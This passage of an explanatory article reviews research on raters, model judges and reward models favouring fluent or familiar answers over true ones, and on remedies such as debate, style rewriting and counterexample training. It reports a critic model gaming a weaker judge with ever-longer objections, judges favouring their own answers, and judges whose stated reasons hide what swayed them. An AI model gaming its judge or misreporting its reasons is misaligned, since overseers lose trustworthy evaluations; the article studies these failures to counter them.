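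In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 models changed the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults in conversation, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This part of the study tests best-of-N selection with a reward that doesn't measure truth.

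For the open models, picking replies this way made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by a modest 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no significant gain in persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues identify the amount of information as the main mechanism of persuasion. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a persuasion gain of about 0.30 points, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. The reward model's choices added about one claim per conversation for the open models. When told to rely on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that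 were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive, and conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. Adding facts is also unlikely to make a reply easier to read. If training makes a model more convincing and less accurate, researchers would need to count its claims as well as measure perplexity before blaming fluency.

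## Reducing the effect in human raters

A project can make its raters harder to mislead by lowering f, the points they give for ease, or by raising c, the points they give for correctness. Researchers have tested few countermeasures on people who compare model answers, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Accuracy instructions and warnings

Changing the instructions costs almost nothing. In four experiments, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, had people rate statements for either interest or truth, then judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The third experiment, with 68 students, also checked which facts each student knew. The table gives the average truth ratings, from 1 to 6, for false statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard":

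| First task | Fact known, new statement | Fact known, repeated | Fact unknown, new statement | Fact unknown, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | 2.66 | 2.95 | 3.93 | 4.07 |
| Rate truth | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

Judging truth first removed the effect of repetition only when students knew the relevant fact. In the fourth experiment, the benefit was still present after two days, again only when students knew the fact. The protection takes little extra time. In the first experiment, people took 5.6 seconds to judge whether a statement was true and 4.1 seconds to rate how interesting it was, a difference of 1.5 seconds.

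Other evidence suggests that people can sometimes resist the effect without knowing the facts. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, used claims about invented brands, which nobody could have known to be true or false. After 527 people read some of the claims, they rated those claims as truer than new ones, even when the claims had been labelled as advertising. Another 519 people judged the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and they later rated repeated and new claims about equally. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier judgment and rely on that instead of on how easy the claim is to process. They also cite an experiment in which the effect returned after a week's delay.

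The evidence on warnings is mixed. In the first experiment of *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020), 220 students read 36 trivia claims and judged their truth three to six days later. Some were warned before reading that half the claims were false. Across three experiments, repetition increased judged truth more than twice as much without such a warning, but a warning given only before the final judgment made no detectable difference. Ye and colleagues pooled the literature and found no reliable benefit from warnings at either point. They suggest that warnings added little because many participants were already judging truth at first exposure. Money doesn't seem to help. According to Nieman Lab's *paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021), a $1 bonus for accuracy made no difference, even with repeated reminders.

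These experiments are a poor match for most rating work. A rater usually sees an answer only once, when judging it, which corresponds to the final judgment in an experiment. Most raters first heard the lightning proverb years ago, and no instruction can change how they first processed it. Judging accuracy early is more likely to help when the same false claim appears in many answers, because a rater who has assessed it once should be less swayed by it for the next few days.

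Instructions to focus on accuracy may work better against smooth presentation than against familiar content. Jalbert and colleagues cite studies in which stressing accuracy reduced the influence of easily legible print more than the influence of repetition. Awkward wording differs from both faint print and unfamiliar claims, so a project would still have to test the instruction on its own raters.

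Telling people which statements are false has stronger support than a general warning. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, feedback at the end of the first session reversed the effect for false statements (g = −1.12), while labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect (g = 0.04). These figures come from only seven and five effect sizes, respectively. A project could give raters practice questions on common misconceptions and correct their mistakes, but this would protect them only against the misconceptions covered.

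### Separate questions about correctness

A rater asked for an overall preference has to decide how to weigh clarity against correctness. Asking about correctness separately removes that decision. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an early example of such targeted questions from 2022, when DeepMind researchers asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice.

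Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't give them knowledge they lack. When Wu and Aji separated accuracy from helpfulness and language, language models' evaluations improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but crowdworkers' did not.

Raters may be less swayed by fluency when they can check answers against a reference. In *MARO* (2026), six reviewers compared 240 pairs of answers to questions about Korean policy reports. For each pair, they saw a reference answer and the relevant source passages, but not which system had written which answer. On separate questions, they rated one system's answers more readable and the other's more complete and more accurate about dates, with no reliable difference in overall correctness. So their preference for the readable answers did not clearly carry over into their correctness ratings. But no comparison group gave only an overall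 score, so the study can't show that asking separate questions prevented a bias.

Raters can also go through an answer claim by claim and mark each error. Translation evaluators already do something similar, marking the exact words that are wrong. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested a second pass, in which a rater revises an earlier set of marks, and found that it improved the quality of the ratings. To check whether raters trusted the earlier marks too much, the researchers planted false ones. Raters removed most of these, but a minority often left them in place. A second pass is therefore useful, but it adds cost, and careless raters can approve the earlier marks without checking them.

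It seems sensible to ask about individual claims before asking for a preference, so that raters don't look for reasons to support a winner they have already chosen. None of these studies tested question order.

### Rewriting answers in one style

If both answers have the same style, raters can't favour one for being smoother. A project could have a language model rewrite the two lightning answers in short, plain sentences, ask raters which rewrite is correct, and apply their verdict to the original texts. The training data for a reward model would then include pairs in which an awkward true answer is preferred to a smooth false one.

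The main risk is that rewriting loses content, as in Mao and colleagues' translations, or makes hedged claims sound more certain. Someone therefore has to compare the claims before and after, which may take as long as checking whether they are true. Rewriting also leaves the proverb as familiar as it was. If the project wants to reward clear writing, raters need to see the original wording when they judge clarity.

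### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

A public leaderboard can't easily rewrite every answer, but it can adjust the votes afterwards. Since 2024, Arena has published rankings that adjust for length and formatting. The method adds style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)))

Here a and b are the scores of the two models, x₁ is the difference in length between their answers, and the other x's are differences in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The regression estimates the scores and the weights (γ) together from all the votes. The ranking then uses only the scores, so it compares the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

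Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's answers are always twice as long as model B's and win 60 per cent of the time, a lead of 0.41 points on the log-odds scale. Let x₁ be the difference in length divided by the total length, which here is one third, and let γ₁ be the coefficient on x₁. If the estimate of γ₁ from votes on all the other models is 1.2, length accounts for 1.2 × 1/3 = 0.40 points of the lead, and the two models are almost equal after adjusting for length.

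This adjustment covers only measured features, and smooth wording isn't one of them. Adding perplexity as a proxy would be risky because correct answers may also be more predictable. Likewise, if longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, the regression already counts some of that quality as style. If a model always writes smoothly, its votes alone aren't enough to determine how much of its score comes from smoothness.

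Even a perfect adjustment would remove only f. Raters with c close to zero would then be unbiased but still unable to tell which answer was true. The adjustment also corrects the ranking of models without changing any individual vote for a false answer.

### Making text harder to read

Some psychologists have proposed making text harder to read so that people think more carefully, but the evidence for this has not replicated. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three questions whose obvious answers are wrong, and those who read them in a faint, small font made fewer mistakes. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled 17 studies of the same questions, with more than 7,000 participants, and found that a hard-to-read font had no effect on scores. In a rating project, such a font would slow raters down, and one answer would still be more smoothly worded than the other.

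### How raters read, and what they can check

Raters can't notice an error in a passage they skipped. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of model answers before choosing the more helpful one. The researchers blurred the text except where the participant pointed the mouse, so they could tell which words each person had read and for how long.

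People often skipped words near the end of an answer, on average about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They reread something in 54 per cent of trials, including the chosen answer in 38 per cent and the rejected one in 25 per cent. When they reread, they usually looked at the chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues think people may do this to confirm their choice before submitting.

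This way of reading could favour smooth text. If awkward wording makes a rater give up on an answer early, they will miss any correct information later in it. But the study did not measure how smooth the answers were, and people may stop reading an answer because it is bad. Pointing a mouse at each word is also slower than ordinary reading. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. Having raters mark every claim would have a similar effect, since they would have to reach the end.

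Extra time is unlikely to help much unless raters use it to check claims. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment used all their time and were still misled. Search tools are not enough either, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had them and still missed most of the errors. A project could require raters to paste in the sentence that supports or contradicts each claim. This would show which checks raters skipped, although their searches could still turn up pages that repeat a misconception.

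Expertise raises c more directly, as the experts in Wu and Aji's first experiment showed, but experts are expensive, and help that looks authoritative can mislead them. *EduPanel* (2026) gave experts a model judge's ratings of teaching videos, and the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But when the researchers planted errors in the ratings, the errors misled the experts in about 17 per cent of cases.

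### Opposing arguments

A rater who can't check an answer may still be able to compare arguments about it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that may be right or wrong.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early success with debate. The debaters had the text of a science-fiction story, and the judges had only a question and two possible answers. Human judges chose correctly 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent after a debate. Model judges were correct 48, 54 and 76 per cent of the time, respectively.

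Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, for instance by generating several and keeping the one another model predicted the judge would prefer. This made a model judge more accurate in debates, where the side with the correct answer gained more than its opponent. It made the judge less accurate in consultancies, where an advocate for a wrong answer became more convincing and had no opponent to contradict it.

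The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story that made its answer right. They also limited each debater to 150 words a turn, which kept length from deciding the result.

Debate has since helped people judge real-world claims, though the effect was smaller. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Their final judgments had a correlation with the truth of 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after a consultancy.

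In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while consultancy left it near 50. The improvement was statistically significant, but the percentages imply only 92 judges, too few to show that 58 per cent is better than a coin toss. Combining independent votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy to 65 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

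Debate was less reliable for the model judges, which are all older than the strongest current models. These are the results for judges that Carro and colleagues had not instructed to hold a particular belief:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
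| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debate gave them little new information and could lead them to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

A simpler arrangement has one model answer the question and another criticise or endorse the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three of the pairs, the critic made the judge more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than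 the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so a project may not need a full debate.

A critic can also exploit a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems to act as both solver and critic, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. With a limit of up to 150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic.

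A fluent opponent is therefore most useful when it can point to evidence that the judge can check. It does harm when it argues for a falsehood unopposed, or when the judge rewards it for writing more. None of these experiments varied how smoothly the original answers read, so they can't show whether debate lowers f or only raises c.

### A design for the lightning pair

Suppose that a project's raters know little about lightning but have all heard the proverb, so that c is 0.4 and f is 0.9. The project could show both answers in one style, give raters the National Weather Service's page on lightning myths, or do both. With invented values for what each change achieves, the true answer would do as follows against the proverb:

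| Design | c | f | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no source | 0.4 | 0.9 | 38% |
| Same style, no source | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| Original wording, with source | 3 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Same style, with source | 3 | 0 | 95% |

Giving raters a source makes a larger difference than rewriting both answers in the same style, but rewriting is particularly useful when no source is available. If 25 raters voted independently, the majority would choose the true answer about 10 per cent of the time with the original wording and about 85 per cent of the time once both answers had the same style. Real raters who share a misconception would not be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

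The project can make both changes for this pair. The awkward answer could become "Yes. Lightning often strikes tall, isolated structures repeatedly, some of them more than 20 times a year", and the proverb is plain enough to leave alone. Raters would first check each claim against the page. They would then see the original wording and say which answer they preferred overall, and the project would store that preference separately from the verdict on correctness. A critic would add little because the page answers the question. On a question with a long source, a critic could save raters time by quoting the relevant passage.

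## Reducing the effect in model judges and reward models

Developers can change a model judge in ways they can't change a human rater, such as retraining it or giving it a new prompt for every question. The remedies differ in how much they rely on the judge's own preferences. Checking answers against outside evidence relies on them least, and retraining relies on them most, because it tries to improve the preferences but the judge still decides by them.

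### Checks in place of preferences

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether each answer agrees with it. If the reference is "Lightning can strike the same place many times", the proverb contradicts it, however familiar the proverb is. For code, automated tests can replace the judge. For a long factual answer, a judge can split the text into claims and check whether a trusted source supports each one. The awkward lightning answer makes two main claims, that lightning strikes tall, isolated structures repeatedly and that some of them receive more than twenty strikes a year. The judge could check both against the National Weather Service's figure for the Empire State Building.

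These checks have weaknesses too. A reference can contain a misconception, a search can return a page that repeats one, and looking up claims does not reveal what an answer left out. Tests can be too easy, like the two that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs. A judge should run a test instead of predicting its result, since GPT-5 often judged its own faulty programs correct. A critic or a debate can help a judge find errors when the judge can verify the points raised.

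Many questions cannot be checked this way, including whether advice suits a particular person, whether a summary emphasises the right points, or whether a forecast will come true. Suppose checks settle 70 of 100 pairs correctly, and the judge picks the better answer in 38 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 81 per cent, but all its errors are in the 30 unchecked pairs. A project should therefore report accuracy on those pairs separately.

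A rubric is not a check on a judge whose own opinion decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of answers to medical questions ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken this self-preference, so the rubric was not the cause. The paper concludes that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, although a direct test would have to compare different rubrics.

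### Removing style from the comparison

Formatting is the easiest part of style to remove, because a program can strip headings, lists and bold type without changing a word. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the effect of formatting by giving five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 per cent of the time. Better readability, at least as these two people saw it, therefore doesn't explain most of the judges' preference.

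Differences in wording are harder to remove, because a model has to rewrite the answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They measured self-preference as

how often the judge chose its own answers − how often a panel of other models chose them

When two Llama 3.1 base models judged each other's answers, the attractive style reduced this difference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. Both reductions are about 60 per cent, somewhat more than the third to a half that Żatuchin gives for the study as a whole.

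The smaller model still favoured its own answers by 7 points after the rewrite. The subtraction also hides any preference the judge shares with the panel, such as a general bias towards model-written text. On a sample of 100 questions, the panel agreed with people 74 per cent of the time, so it is only a rough standard of quality.

The choice of rewriting model matters. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing some words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but having the judge paraphrase the answers increased both self-recognition and harmful self-preference. The paper attributes this to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once style no longer separates them. If so, a judge that has absorbed the lightning proverb would still favour it in any wording, and rewriting would expose the false belief without correcting it.

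Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is simpler but seems to achieve little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the names reduced self-preference by about 8 per cent. Chae and colleagues found that the label "your own" raised scores, but that label explicitly identifies the work as the judge's own, which a model's name may not do. The medical judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers, so replacing a judge with another model from the same family is unlikely to help.

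Developers can also adjust the results after judging, without changing the answers. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for the AlpacaEval benchmark. These rates estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Arena later made a similar adjustment for human votes.

Judges differ in how they treat length, so a length correction has to suit the judge it is applied to. On pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B strongly preferred the longer answer (a bias score of 0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). A correction estimated from Llama's verdicts would strengthen Claude's preference for shorter answers. When the shorter answer was incomplete, each of the study's five judges chose the longer one at least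 88 per cent of the time, and a length correction could take away some of the credit the longer answer deserved.

Correcting for perplexity is even riskier. Wang and colleagues' correction for search systems sometimes went too far, and Xion and Nejdl's results suggest that perplexity may be the wrong property to adjust for.

### Correcting the judge

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure and reduce a judge's preference for predictable text. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score sentences that people had already scored, and defined

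bias score = rank correlation between the text's log probability and (judge's score − human score)

The score is positive if the judge rates predictable text higher than people do, and zero if its errors are unrelated to predictability. To reduce the bias, the researchers found the eight training examples that showed it most clearly, such as a correct but improbable sentence that the judge had marked down, and put them in the judge's prompt with their human scores. The comparison prompt contained eight randomly chosen examples, so only the choice of examples differed.

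The judges scored two kinds of text, English sentences written from structured data and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. These are the results across all criteria, where agreement is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's:

| Task and judge | Bias before | Bias after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
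| Sentences from data, Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction, Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The method nearly eliminated Llama's bias on sentences written from data, but most of the bias remained for Llama on grammar and for GPT-3.5 on both tasks. The reductions on grammar were small enough to be due to chance, and those on sentences written from data narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. On whether a sentence stated the data correctly, the criterion closest to truth, Llama's bias fell from 0.21 to −0.01 and GPT-3.5's from 0.36 to 0.32.

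Ohi and colleagues measured predictability by the log probability of the whole text, which normally falls as a text gets longer. A judge that overrated short texts would therefore also appear to favour predictable ones. The researchers could not obtain GPT-3.5's probabilities and used Llama's instead, so the GPT-3.5 results don't show how it scores text to which it assigns a high probability itself.

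The same problem affects judgments of correctness. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found that models checking solutions to maths problems were more likely to call a solution wrong the higher its perplexity was for the checker. It proposes reinforcement learning that takes perplexity into account. Maths suits this approach because the training can reward correct verdicts, which is impossible for questions without known answers.

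#### Comparing one quality at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, developed a way to measure self-preference without human ratings. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Yang and colleagues treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each of the twenty then judged such pairs in both orders, which gave

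self-preference = share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − share of other models' pairs in which it chose a designated answer both times

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74 per cent of pairs, compared with 43 per cent for a designated answer by another model, a difference of 0.31. This difference was significantly above or below zero for seventeen of the twenty models, but nine of these favoured other models' answers. It was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at −0.23.

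The subtraction probably doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, as it is meant to. Either answer in a pair by other models can be the designated one, so the second share is half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, regardless of which style it prefers. A judge that prefers long or predictable answers, and also writes them, would therefore have a positive score even if it didn't favour its own work as such. Because the score includes familiarity bias, it is less useful for explaining self-preference, but it is still useful for testing remedies.

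Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that asks the judge which answer is better on each of five qualities (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity). The answer that wins on most of them wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to influence the judge on five narrow questions than on one broad one. In four models selected for their strong self-preference, self-preference fell by 31.5 per cent on average. Much of this came from LongCat, whose score fell by 69.9 per cent, while the other three fell by an average of less than 20 per cent. The judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers.

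The majority rule is flawed for judging truth because the lightning proverb could lose on accuracy and depth but still win on relevance, logic and clarity, for a three-to-two victory. Anyone who needs to know which answer is true should use the accuracy verdict alone, or at least not let an answer win if it loses on accuracy.

Some of the apparent bias that a remedy removes may be ordinary error. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for such error on the maths benchmark MATH500, apparent self-preference fell by 98.8 per cent on average. A tester should apply that control both before and after the remedy to avoid mistaking a gain in accuracy for a reduction in bias.

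#### Prompts, votes and reasoning

The most effective prompt that Soumik tested combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and was run twice, with the answers in opposite orders. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, it raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not significant. Flash reached 71 per cent agreement, the highest of any set-up, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

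People's votes also reflect a preference for smooth text, so these gains don't show that the judges became better at recognising truth. Some of the improvement could come from declaring more ties. The method declares a tie when the two orders give different winners, and a tie counts as correct if the human verdict was a tie.

Reasoning alone does not reliably reduce self-preference. It sometimes slightly raised the scores of the judges Yang and colleagues tested, and the earlier studies of harmful self-preference reported conflicting effects. A vote among several judges can help, but it does not correct a preference they all share.

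An instruction to ignore smooth wording would be easy to add, but warnings can backfire. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that warned three models about various reasoning biases. The warnings made the models' choices depend much less on the order of the options, but slightly lowered accuracy on problems involving probability and decisions.

The same researchers also tried activation steering, which identifies a direction in a model's internal activity associated with a bias and subtracts it while the model runs. This reduced biased responses by 26 to 32 per cent. It hardly affected Llama's other abilities but lowered Qwen's performance by up to 19 percentage points. None of these tests concerned fluency. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

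### Correcting the reward model

A reward model learns its preferences from recorded choices, so developers can also try to correct those preferences by adding new choices to the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that can get an answer chosen without improving it: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and compared the choices of people, four reward models and three model judges. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

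The training data was part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the answer with lists 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer used them, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one used it. The reward models exaggerated such patterns. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

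To counteract this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They kept the same answer as the winner, so the new pairs trained the reward model not to prefer an answer just for having the feature. After further training on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often people and reward models chose the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

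The reward models still disagreed with people on almost a third of the pairs. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 3.8 for flattery and 4.7 for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the models had originally chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and answers with lists about as often.

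This study did not vary perplexity or ease of reading. But the reward models it tested chose jargon-heavy answers more often than people did, so we shouldn't assume that reward models favor easy text.

In an earlier project, *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) created 8,504 pairs of answers in which the worse answer was well written but contained a serious error or answered a slightly different question. After they added these pairs to the training data of a judge and a reward model, the judge's accuracy on 80 handmade cases rose from 66.3 to 85.0 per cent and the reward model's from 71.3 to 77.5 per cent.

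One category in this test, "familiar knowledge", is close to the lightning example. In these cases the wrong answer repeats something well known, such as an idiom, instead of doing what the prompt asked. The judge's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 83.3 per cent, but the reward model's fell from 91.7 to 58.3 per cent. There were only 12 such cases, so the reward model went from 11 correct to 7, which could be due to chance. But it shows that a better overall score can hide a decline on the cases that matter most to a project concerned with misconceptions.

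Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. GPT-4 wrote most of their losing answers, so a model could learn to reject GPT-4's style instead of errors. Suppose the smoother answer loses 70 per cent of the added pairs and wins the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that responded only to smoothness would fit these pairs best with an f of ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, and would then penalise smooth answers even when they are true.

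To avoid this, developers could add equal numbers of two kinds of pairs: those in which an awkward true answer beats a smooth false one, and those in which a smooth true answer beats an awkward false one. Correctness would then always predict the winner, while smoothness would be useless for predicting it. This proposal is based on the formula and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### The judge's stated reasons

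When a judge explains its verdict after a correction, an explanation that mentions only accuracy is poor evidence that the correction worked. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added labels such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", then swapped the labels without changing the texts. GPT-4o chose the first answer to the factual questions 72 per cent of the time when it was labelled as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, but only 42 per cent of the time when the labels were reversed. Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned a label.

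A larger study by some of the same researchers found more variety. In Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Who Never Admits*, six judges saw labels about the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, as well as the date and source of the text. These were three of the results:

| Judge and texts | Label | Shift in choices when labels were swapped | Reasons mentioning the label |
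|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |

A model judge's stated reasons can leave out something that influenced its verdict or include something that had little effect. Claude never mentioned a label that its choices depended on heavily, while Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which had almost no effect on the verdict.

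The two studies share a design and some team members, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Labels are also easier for a judge to name in an explanation than smooth wording is. A judge swayed by wording could honestly mention clarity, or describe the smoother answer as more accurate, and readers couldn't tell from the explanation whether the wording had affected the verdict. Testers therefore have to change the wording and see whether the verdict changes.

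### An acceptance test

To check whether a remedy has worked, the tester can run the four-version test on the judge before and after the change, using the same questions and asking the judge each time which answer is true. With a reward model, the tester doesn't need to count votes, because the difference between the model's scores for two answers already gives the lead in points. Any test of this kind could use a precaution from *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which treated a shift in the judge's score as bias only after people confirmed that the rewrites had not noticeably changed the answer's quality.

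The table gives invented results for a judge before any change and after four possible remedies:

| Judge | True answer wins when smoother | True answer wins when rougher | c | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 90% | 60% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Successful correction | 80% | 78% | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Judge now mostly guesses | 55% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Overcorrection | 60% | 90% | 1.30 | −0.90 |
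| Reference answer added | 98% | 89% | 2.99 | 0.90 |

A correction for fluency passes only if it lowers f without lowering c. The guessing judge fails because it has lost nearly all its sensitivity to truth, even though its f is close to zero. Ohi and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which would show no bias in a judge that scored texts at random.

The judge must still reject nonsense. A judge that has learned to distrust predictable text might start to prefer scrambled text, which has very high perplexity. The tester can check for this with the scrambled-text check from *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. A second set of pairs should contain coherent answers of clearly different quality. Yang and colleagues used 100 such pairs and required a judge to choose the better answer at least 80 per cent of the time.

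A correction should also avoid penalising smooth true answers, but a fall in their win rate doesn't necessarily indicate a penalty. In the successful correction, their win rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent because they no longer receive extra points for smoothness. If the judge were penalising smoothness, f would be below zero, as it is for the overcorrected judge. The tester can confirm a penalty by pairing smooth true answers with awkward true ones and asking the judge which is more accurate. A judge that picks the awkward answer well over half the time is penalising smoothness.

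Adding a reference answer doesn't lower f in the example, so it fails as a correction for fluency. But the rougher true answer wins 89 per cent of the time, more often than after the successful correction. Someone who only needs correct verdicts could reasonably prefer the reference, but anyone using the judge on questions without references would still need to reduce f.

With 200 independent comparisons in each half of the test, the 95 per cent interval for f after the successful correction is about −0.18 to 0.30. That is enough to show that f fell from 0.90, but not to rule out a modest remaining bias. Halving the interval's width would take about 800 comparisons in each half.

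The test questions should be new to the judge and, in particular, not come from the examples used to correct it. The tester should again report results for misconceptions separately, and should also report the number of ties, since extra ties can hide a bias. If the remedy rewrites answers before judging, the test has to include the rewriting step, because dropping a "not" there could turn a true answer into a false one.
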